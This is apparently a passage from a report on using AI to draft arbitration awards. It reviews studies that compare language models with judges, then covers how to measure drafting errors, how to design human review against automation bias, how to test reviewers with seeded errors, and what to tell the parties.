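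Having people grade hundreds of drafts is expensive, so an institution may want to use another model instead. The evidence that this works is weak so far. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, agreement between an AI grader and the average of the human graders on whether AI-written answers should pass had a kappa of only 0.40, though there were just 15 such answers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models judge whether sources supported the claims made from them. On the 378 hardest claim-source pairs, where the models disagreed and a person decided, individual models agreed with that person on factual support only 43% to 67% of the time. Several models could reasonably sort the easy citations and send the ones they disagree on to a lawyer.

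### Models and judges on the same case

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, by repeating an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges.

In the case, a woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials present it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide only which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. They made eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed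 more sympathetic.

GPT-5 gave the answer that Posner and Saran counted as correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. Some judges wrongly reasoned that the two people lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, although the legal test is where they lived at the time. Others may have been avoiding the cap on compensation. The judges chose Nebraska law in 69% of decisions, although it was the expected answer in only 54%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation, but the sample is too small to be sure.

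The real gap is probably narrower than 100% to 52%. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections. Under Wyoming's rule, which leaves less room for judgment, the judges gave the expected answer in 10 of 13 decisions and GPT-5 gave it in 100 of 100. The model still did better, but 13 decisions are too few for a reliable rate. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

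A bigger limitation is that the 200 runs are one model's repeated answers to eight versions of one dispute. They show that GPT-5 is steady on this question but provide little evidence of its error rate on others. The model received the facts already found, both sides' arguments and the text of every authority. It didn't have to interpret exhibits or calculate a sum, and its decision was a single word. A problem like the missing email in the trench case could not have come up. Posner and Saran left out real cases because the right answer is often unclear, the model may have seen the judgment, and most disputes end without a published one. Those are good reasons for designing an experiment this way, but an institution has to test a model on real files before using it to handle them.

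Posner and Saran also tested seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while most of the others scored between 75% and 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%. It gave the expected answer in every South Dakota run and the wrong one in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. An average score can make a consistent error like this look like guessing, so an institution should break its results down by type of issue.

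Their earlier study, *Judge AI*, is now mainly of historical interest. It first appeared in January 2025 and gave the war crimes appeal 100 times to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model mostly followed precedent, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. This matched the behavior of 91 law students but not that of 31 judges. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from a summary, as many drafting systems do.

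Writing a whole decision is harder than choosing between two answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but scored below 40% for legal reasoning. The best drafts looked professional to non-experts, but the examiners found wrong judicial panels and a nonexistent provision. Newer models would presumably do better, but the exam is closer to a drafting system's job than the car accident is.

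The outcomes of real disputes also depend on how well each side argues. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used summaries of 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups then decided between arguments by different writers. Because the writers were assigned to sides at random, each should have won about half the time if writing quality made no difference. On average, the stronger writer won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the deciding model.

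Some sensitivity to the quality of a submission is proper, since a court is supposed to respond to good arguments. It is more worrying when a homeowner who writes her own submission faces a company with a law firm. An institution can test for this sensitivity by having a lawyer rewrite the weaker submission without adding facts or legal points, then rerunning the case.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order in which the parties appeared, which changed between 11% and 58% of results, depending on the model. For the best models, this may be mostly chance. Reversing the order changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, but in a separate test without arguments, one version of that model gave its usual answer in 92% of runs, so two identical runs could differ up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Order probably did matter for a version of the small model GPT-5-nano, where 58% of results changed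 and the same calculation gives at most 40%. That version also seemed among the least swayed by good writing, probably because it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

### The figures to collect

All the test results in this part are invented, apart from those of named studies.

If an institution checks every authority cited in 300 test drafts and finds none invented, the true rate could still be about 1% of drafts. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean drafts gives approximately the same limit. At 5,000 drafts a year, a 1% rate would mean 50 drafts with an invented authority. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean drafts. Real authorities that do not support the point they are cited for need a separate count.

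**Consistency.** Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their 500 legal questions 20 times and defined stability as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favour one party, stability is 70%. The three main models they tested, all from 2024, gave conflicting answers to between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the model weighed the arguments. Even 20 runs can miss an unstable answer. If one run in 20 goes the other way on average, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will agree.

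*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences varied much less. This consistency benefits defendants, whose punishment should not depend on which judge they get, but only if the sentences are about right. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes older models that were more consistent than human jurors but shared their biases.

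**Party swaps.** In 400 construction cases, the owner is usually a well-known developer and the contractor a small firm. The institution swaps their names and company descriptions but leaves the contract, facts and arguments unchanged. Twelve results change, 10 in the contractor's favour. If the identities made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then be 158 in 4,096, so a two-sided exact test gives p of about 0.04. The contractors seem to have done better under the developers' names.

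This is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. If one of the 10 changes had gone the other way, p would have been about 0.15. An institution that tests 20 characteristics should also expect about one result below 0.05 by chance, so it should repeat the test on fresh cases. The size of the effect also matters, and here the net shift is 8 cases in 400, or 2%. The institution should compare the sums awarded too, since a bias can lower the amount without changing who wins.

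To measure how often the system omits evidence, lawyers first list the documents that a sound decision would have to deal with, 400 in total across 100 cases. They then run the system, and its drafts omit 24 of the documents (6%), affecting 18 of the 100 cases. Next, they give the model the missing text and rerun those 18 cases to see how many results change. Breaking the omission rate down by format is especially useful. If the drafts omit 2% of typed documents but 30% of photographs, the fault is probably in the software that extracts the text.

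If 50 of 100 draft awards are $2,000 too high and the other 50 are $2,000 too low, the average error is zero although every draft is wrong. The average size of the errors, ignoring direction, is $2,000, but it would be the same if five drafts were wrong by $40,000 and the other 95 were correct. An institution should therefore report the share of drafts outside its accepted margin of error, the largest error, and the average error in each direction for contractors and owners.

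### After launch

Tests on closed cases cannot reveal every error that will occur in live ones, so the institution has to keep checking while the system is in use. Each month it can draw a random sample of signed awards and have someone decide those cases again from the files. It should also examine awards that look risky, such as those with large sums or many unreadable exhibits, but keep those results separate from the random sample. Otherwise, the measured error rate will rise whenever staff get better at choosing suspicious cases.

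An institution should set in advance the number of errors that triggers an investigation. If it checks only a small number of drafts, it can still take months to notice that the system has got worse. Suppose the system had a material error rate of 4% before launch and the institution rechecks 50 drafts a month, so that it expects two errors. If it investigates at six or more, a false alarm will occur in about 1.4% of months. But if the true rate doubles to 8%, six or more errors will turn up in only about one month in five, and the institution has only an even chance of noticing within three months. Counting all 150 drafts from a quarter together and investigating at 11 or more errors raises that chance to about two-thirds, with a similar number of false alarms over a year.

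Some events should prompt action immediately. The triggers below are invented.

| What happens | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Material errors in the random sample | 11 in 150 drafts | Find the cause, and stop proposing outcomes in the affected type of case |
| An invented authority in a signed award | One | Check every draft by the same version |
| Arbitrators change outcomes more or less often | Half or double the usual rate | Recheck a sample from the files |
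| A new model or new instructions | Any change | Rerun the closed cases before release |

If arbitrators start changing fewer outcomes, the drafts may have improved, or the arbitrators may have stopped checking them properly.

The error rate can also rise without any change in the software if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a system makes material errors in 3% of construction cases and 9% of commercial ones. If commercial cases grow from a tenth of the caseload to half, the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 6%. Reporting the rate for each type of case separately shows the cause. Ideally, the institution would test the system on closed commercial cases before accepting live ones.

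An AI system must be fully retested when its model changes, because a newer model can be worse at a particular task. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of runs, but the later GPT-4.1 did so in only 50%. Suppliers can also force a change of model. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for Suttle and Lillis's follow-up experiment, so they had to use its successor, and they reran the original prompts to keep the comparison fair.

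The old and new versions of a system should decide the same closed cases. In a hypothetical retest on 200 of them, the new version corrects 14 of the old one's errors but makes six new ones. An exact test on 14 against six gives p of about 0.12, so the improvement may be chance. Someone should read all six new errors, because they could share a cause that will affect hundreds of live cases. The institution should also withhold some test cases from the system's developers, who would otherwise adjust its instructions until it did well on the test.

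### What the American Arbitration Association has published

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* reports that construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback on every phase of the process before launch. In February 2026, the association mentioned an AI Governance Committee, rigorous testing, and a pilot in which arbitrators commented on how the system identified claims, evaluated evidence and explained its analysis. Later that month, it said that it also evaluates reliability and possible bias to support expansion into new types of cases.

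Didia gave the fullest account in March, when she told an interviewer that the American Arbitration Association scores performance continuously, monitors for deterioration and sends problems to the teams responsible. She also said that systems need to be revalidated when their underlying models change, and that many organisations don't know which models their tools run on.

None of these accounts gives an error rate, the number of test cases, a definition of error or the result of a bias test. In an information sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) promises "speed, efficiency, and accuracy", but the sheet's impact figures concern time and cost. The association's comparison of disagreement rates comes closest to a test result.

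The tests on closed cases are especially important because the caseload is low. When Didia described continuous scoring in March, live awards could not yet have shown how accurate the system was. The association could publish how many closed cases it used, what it counted as an error, how many errors it found and which model version it tested, without identifying any party.

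## Organising the human review of draft decisions

An institution that knows how often its drafts are wrong also needs to know how many of the mistakes its reviewers will catch. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts and 80 of them contain a material error. The reviewers correct 60% of these, or 48, and miss the other 32. They also introduce mistakes into 1% of the 920 sound drafts, or about nine, so about 41 of the signed decisions are wrong.

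Without any review, 80 decisions would have been wrong, so the reviewers have roughly halved the number of errors. But if they had introduced errors into 5% of the correct drafts, they would have added 46 mistakes while removing 48, and the parties would have paid for a review that reduced the total by only two. The process therefore has to help reviewers find errors without making them suspicious of every draft.

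### Why a signature proves so little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in fields such as aviation, people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In the invented roofing case, an arbitrator who accepted the wrong date for the owner's email would be acting on wrong advice. The arbitrator in the trench case overlooked a problem because nothing in the draft pointed to the photograph of the owner's approval.

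Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or an answer seen early on. An arbitrator who thinks a draft award of $34,000 is too low might raise it to $37,000, although the file alone would have led the same person to $43,000. Legal training does not remove the effect. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring influenced their decisions. Extra time helps more with inattention than with anchoring, since a reviewer can read every exhibit and still start from the wrong figure.

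An arbitrator's signature establishes who is responsible for the award, but not how much work that person did on it. The rule against delegation requires the arbitrator who signs to have decided the case.

Even when no AI is involved, people can approve decisions without checking them carefully. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which it can grant when the defendant does not respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too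 old to sue on.

### What the AI Act requires of reviewers and suppliers

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Under Article 26(2), the court or institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

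The Act does not specify how many errors a reviewer should catch, how long a review should take, or whether the reviewer should see the evidence before the draft. It requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, but has no such rule for judgments. A supplier might therefore display a warning about over-reliance and consider the duty met. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to work.

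Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 of the Act makes only suppliers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although this bias also depends on workload and working conditions, which the institution controls. The supplier controls only the screen and the instructions. They think Article 26(2) can be read to extend the duty to institutions, which seems sensible, since an on-screen warning can't make up for a four-minute review.

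Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and the result of a legal proceeding can be checked only against another proceeding, not an independent answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. They also warn that a cautious supplier may overcorrect by encouraging reviewers to distrust the system, and distrustful reviewers will spoil more drafts that were sound.

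Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The same standard could reasonably apply to an arbitral institution.

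### What the experiments found

The early evidence comes from criminal courts, where judges received a risk score rather than a draft. From 2017, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge a score and a bail recommendation only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge released people without cash bail in 705 of the 948 cases with a score and 705 of the 943 cases with no score.

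A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), set out a method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), analyses of the trial found that judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time and that the score did not significantly change their error rates. Automatically following the recommendation would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often.

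Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores and concluded that their effect on judges has been modest at most. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and the review found no sign that they used them as a shortcut. In one sentencing system, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This is good evidence that judges do not automatically follow a machine's recommendations. It is weaker evidence about draft decisions, which the review excluded. Rejecting a finished draft takes more work, because the arbitrator has to write another one, whereas a judge can ignore a risk score without losing time.

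Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve people's use of such advice, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole on the basis of short profiles. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The researchers simulated both the charts and the recommendations, which were right half the time. Participants were right in about 60% of cases throughout. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

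Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the charts made decisions fairer, but the whole improvement could be due to the number of cases, which doubled at each step. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but an unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

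Studies of lay participants may also be a poor guide to how professionals behave. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who try to finish quickly and have no stake in the result. Arbitrators have expertise and a reputation to protect, but those on a fixed fee also have a reason to hurry.

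The closest experiment to reviewing an AI draft is one that Worledge and colleagues ran after their audit. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real debt files, with up to ten minutes per file. Half of the reviews used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which judged whether each of seven legal requirements was met and linked its answer to passages in the file. With the assistant, students were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with about 88% without it, and took 26% less time.

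The students' catch rates are more relevant here, although the numbers are small. Of 11 defects that should have prevented judgment, students without the assistant caught 8 and students with it caught 9. Of 18 requests for too much money, students without it caught 11 and students with it caught 17. Both groups found 3 of the 6 gaps in the chain of companies that had owned the debt. Students with the assistant also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly finding a judgment-blocking defect in 9% of the sound cases, compared with 18% for students without it.

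Students using the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but on the items it got wrong, they tended to do worse than students who had never seen its answer. The benefit of correct advice outweighed this automation bias. The students were new to the work, had more time than the court's attorneys, and used the assistant for one session. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance may develop over weeks or months, and plan a year-long study with the court.

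The largest trial, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's older GPT-4 models. In a district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and training in using it, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the rate of appeals did not rise. Appeals are a weak measure of errors, because many losing parties cannot afford to appeal and some mistakes go unnoticed. The trial did not measure how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught.

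None of these experiments tested arbitrators or measured how well a professional finds errors in a complete draft decision. An institution therefore has to choose its review process partly by analogy and then test it on its own reviewers.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

The obvious protection against anchoring is to have reviewers decide provisionally before they see the system's answer. Some judges already work this way. Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after reaching his own decision (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns fellow judges that AI can start to shape their analysis if they turn to it before reviewing the record.

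Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI system's answer. In the study, 150 lay people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI system gave the opposite of the answer the statements supported. In that case, 66% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

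The first group's advantage did not last once they had seen the AI's answer and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43% of them gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the wrong answer, but many seem to have lost confidence in a correct view and moved to "medium" probability.

Specialists can also abandon a correct first view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated whether a tissue measurement was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice at a higher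 rate than that.

The arbitrator should therefore write down a provisional view and give a reason for any departure from it. Before the platform reveals the draft, the arbitrator could record a short answer on each issue and the main exhibit supporting it. If the final decision differs, the arbitrator would name the evidence or rule that justified the change. This takes time even when the draft is right, and the arbitrator could become anchored to the written view. It still seems better than the AI Arbitrator's sequence, in which the system's analysis comes first.

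To weaken either anchor, the system could show the reviewer the strongest argument for each party, drawn from that party's own documents, before revealing its proposed outcome. This would be especially useful in the Shenzhen court, where the judge decides first. Schlegel observes that if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument for it. However, a model can write a respectable argument for a hopeless claim and make an easy case look close. None of the experiments above tested this method, so an institution should compare error rates with and without it.

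### Checking the draft against the file

Reviewers can test whether a draft's findings are true by checking each one against the exhibit it cites, whereas reading the draft from beginning to end mostly tests whether it makes sense. In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant's links helped most where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. Students made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance owed and 47% fewer in checking the date of the last payment.

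Links to the original text seem to help reviewers more than summaries do. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or an AI summary. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The AI in that experiment is now old, but the reason for the difference probably still holds. Highlighting sends people to the original text, while a summary gives them something else to check.

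A link can take the reviewer only to evidence the system found, so the screen should also list every exhibit the draft does not cite, and the reviewer should open those too. In the trench case, that list would have included the photograph.

Rejecting a finding must also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort. If approval takes one click and a change requires a paragraph of explanation, reviewers will approve more. Asking for a brief reason in both cases removes the difference. Reviewers should also be unable to sign until they have answered every question. The Los Angeles students' website instead counted anything unfinished at the time limit as "satisfied".

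Minimum review times are easy to enforce but less useful than limits on the number of cases per reviewer. A minimum time can stop the fastest approvals, but it does not ensure that reviewers read the file. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the medical experts follow wrong advice more often, though their errors were larger when they did. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles files needed 14 minutes for each, so court staff who are given only four will skip something.

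### The reviewers and their working conditions

A second reviewer catches fewer additional errors when both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. But if each catches 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, together they will catch only 75%, leaving 20 of the 80 errors in the example. If each reviewer can also change the draft alone, together they will make about 18 sound drafts wrong, for a total of 38 wrong decisions, compared with 41 with one reviewer.

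Paying a second reviewer would therefore help very little. It would help more if the two reviewers had to discuss any proposed change, which should prevent many of the changes that spoil drafts, and if they worked differently. One could start from the draft and the other from the file without seeing the draft. Institutions could reserve this arrangement for cases with large sums at stake or many unreadable exhibits.

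Training can affect how people use a tool. In Pakistan, judges who had six 90-minute sessions on JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times more than judges without access, while those given the tool and only a general technology course logged in about 10 times more. The specific training also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving text. That is useful, but different from learning to spot a wrong finding.

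*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for factors such as age and performance in practice rounds. The cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the result does not show that their education caused the difference. For arbitrators, the most promising training is practice on drafts with known errors, followed by an explanation of what they missed.

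The way arbitrators are paid can undo these arrangements. Suppose an arbitrator receives $1,500 per case. Approving a draft after three hours of work earns $500 an hour, but rejecting it and spending ten hours on a new decision earns $150 an hour, so the arbitrator has a financial reason to find the draft acceptable. Paying by the hour removes that reason but rewards slow work and needless rewriting. An institution could instead pay a fixed fee for the review, plus a fee for each issue the arbitrator has to decide afresh, and have someone else check a sample of the rewritten issues. None of the experiments above compared methods of payment.

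The reviewer also needs real power to reject the draft. That includes being able to reach the opposite result without a manager's permission, ask the parties for a missing document, extend the deadline, and send an unsuitable case to the ordinary process. The American Arbitration Association's rules allow five business days for an award, which may be enough time to approve a draft but not to replace it. An arbitrator who rejects many drafts should have no reason to fear getting fewer appointments.

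### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An institution can test whether any of these measures works by planting errors in draft decisions. It takes drafts from closed cases whose answers experienced people have already checked, puts one error into each of 50 drafts, and mixes these with sound ones. The errors should resemble those the system makes, such as a wrong date, an omitted exhibit or a real authority that does not support the point. Reviewers then check the drafts on their usual platform, with the usual deadline and pay.

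If reviewers find 30 of the 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. In the example with 1,000 drafts, that range corresponds to 32 to 52 wrong decisions. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 seeded errors. The sound drafts are also needed to measure how often reviewers change something that was right.

The average catch rate can mislead if the mix of seeded errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose the reviewers found 18 of 20 unsupported authorities but only 12 of 30 omitted exhibits, an overall rate of 60%. If 70 of the system's 80 real errors are omitted exhibits and 10 are unsupported authorities, the reviewers will catch about 37 of the 80, or 46%. The institution should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error. In this example, it would also learn that its arbitrators check citations well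 and should spend more time on the exhibits.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that legal decisions have no independent set of correct answers to be checked against. Seeded errors partly solve this problem, because the institution knows exactly what it changed in the draft. They work best for facts, law and arithmetic. In an assessment of reasonable compensation, a seeded figure is clearly wrong only if it is absurd.

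Test errors must stay out of live disputes, where one could end up in a binding award. The institution should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which files contain the errors. This may make them more careful with every file, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. A handful of tests is not enough to identify a careless reviewer, because someone who catches 60% of errors on average will find two or fewer out of five almost a third of the time.

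### What an override rate means

Institutions can more easily report an override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change in substance. A low rate is ambiguous. For example, two hypothetical institutions might each produce 1,000 drafts, and reviewers at both might introduce errors into 1% of the sound ones.

| | Careful review | Careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 20 | 80 |
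| Errors caught | 19 (95%) | 20 (25%) |
| Sound drafts spoiled | about 10 | about 9 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong decisions signed | about 11 | about 69 |

Two organisations could both report that their arbitrators accept 97% of drafts, even if one's arbitrators sign six times as many wrong decisions as the other's. The difference would show only if the organisations planted errors in some drafts to see whether arbitrators caught them, or had a random sample of cases decided afresh.

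Such figures are easy to misread. In Catalonia, for example, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be following the tool blindly, but we can't tell whether 3.2% is too low without knowing how often they should have disagreed. The 18% figure isn't enough to work this out, because it covers only the high-risk group, and a group can have a higher risk than others even if most of its members never reoffend.

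A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations, while others made worse ones. The judges who improved on the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would misbehave.

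A judge's willingness to follow advice can also change. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticises studies that treat this willingness as fixed, and models it as depending partly on the experiment's design. If an arbitrator's override rate drops from 8% to 3%, the cause may be better drafts, easier cases, a new screen or fatigue. The institution can rule out some of these by reusing the same seeded cases with reviewers who have not seen them.

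### Whether careful review uses up the savings

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how an arbitrator can police a system properly and still save time, which is a strong objection to the whole arrangement. Suppose an arbitrator normally spends six hours reading and deciding a case and four hours writing the award. If a proper review requires reading the file and forming a view first, the draft can save only some of the four hours of writing. The American Arbitration Association hopes to save reading hours, but an arbitrator would find most of the errors during those hours.

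Checking an answer can take less time than finding one. The Los Angeles students were both faster and more accurate with the assistant, so speed and care do not always conflict. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case, which would be roughly 750 hours over 30,000 cases. The saving was large where the answer was a date or a sum on a particular page, but too small to be statistically significant for the chain of ownership, which required more reasoning. The reviewer saves the least time when the finding is that something does not exist, such as the owner's approval of the trench, because the reviewer has to search everything the system searched and whatever it could not read.

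The objection therefore holds for cases that depend on missing evidence or close judgment, but it overstates the problem for cases decided by a few documented facts. An honest claim of savings would include both the review time per case and the share of errors that reviewers catch at that speed, because an institution can always cut review time if nobody counts the errors.

More review is not always worth the price. In the example, spending two more hours on each of the 1,000 drafts might raise the catch rate from 60% to 80% and prevent 16 more wrong decisions. Preventing each error would take 125 hours and cost $37,500 at an assumed $300 an hour, far more than the $9,000 at stake in the trench dispute. If the institution could identify 100 drafts that contained half of the errors, spending the extra two hours on only those drafts would prevent eight wrong decisions at $7,500 each. Parties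 with small claims might reasonably choose the cheaper review, provided they know its catch rate beforehand.

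## Telling the parties and letting them object

Before parties agree to an AI draft, they need several facts, including how often reviewers catch errors. During the case, they need to see how the system has interpreted their positions, and after the award, they need a realistic way to object.

### Before the parties agree

A notice that "the arbitrator may use AI tools" could refer to translating a letter or drafting the award, so the parties learn almost nothing from it. For a system like the AI Arbitrator, an honest notice could be short: "Software will read both sides' documents, propose a result on each issue and write a draft award. The arbitrator will see those proposals before deciding, can change anything, and will sign the award. You will not see the draft." The notice should include the order of events because an arbitrator who reads a proposed answer before deciding may stay close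 to it.

The American Arbitration Association falls short of this on its product page, where it promises "100% Human Judgment". It explains more frankly on its question-and-answer page that the system drafts a recommended award.

The parties should also be told which company runs the model, where it stores their files and for how long, and whether anyone may train a system on those files. The association trained its software on past awards, so a builder might ask whether this dispute will become training material. Consent to training should have its own box to tick, and a builder who refuses should still be able to use the service. The notice should also give the error figures and list any rights the parties give up, such as the right to call the arbitrator to testify.

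According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer dispute resolution will require the body handling a case to tell the parties when automated means influence the outcome, and will let them request human review of it. The amendments also cover older, rule-based software that the AI Act does not.

### What the summary check can catch

The AI Arbitrator's main safeguard during a case is that the parties check its summaries. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this step exists because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. Someone who wrote a submission can quickly see if the summary drops a claim or changes a sum. In the invented trench case, the subcontractor knew what exhibit 14 showed, so a blank space beside that exhibit on the screen would have revealed the problem. If the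 screen had left the exhibit out, the subcontractor would have had to notice that it was missing, which is much harder.

A party has little reason to correct a mistake that helps it. In the roofing case, the late email is the owner's exhibit, so the owner is the first to see a summary that misdates it to 10 May. That date is worth $6,000 to the owner. The roofer has good reason to object but may not see the date until both sides receive the timeline. Each side should therefore see the other's summaries and any edits to them. This would also expose a party who slips a new argument into a "correction".

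Both checks come before the legal analysis. The American Arbitration Association sends the later issue summaries and analyses to the arbitrator alone, so the parties cannot catch a misapplied deadline or a miscalculated loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 80 material errors, suppose 30 of the errors begin in the extracted text, summaries or timeline, and the parties catch 24 of them. If the arbitrators catch 60% of the remaining 56, they miss about 22, compared with 32 without the parties' help.

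The check is less useful to a party without a lawyer. A homeowner can tell when the summary puts the leak in the wrong room, but if she doesn't know that the contract sets a deadline for complaints, she may not notice that it omits the day she first wrote to the roofer. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, stress that many litigants lack the knowledge, money or time to contest what an AI system does. A specific question such as "When did you first tell the roofer, and which document shows it?" would help her more than "Is this summary accurate?" She also needs a person to call, and her approval of the summary should not count as an admission, so that she isn't bound by a software mistake she carelessly approved.

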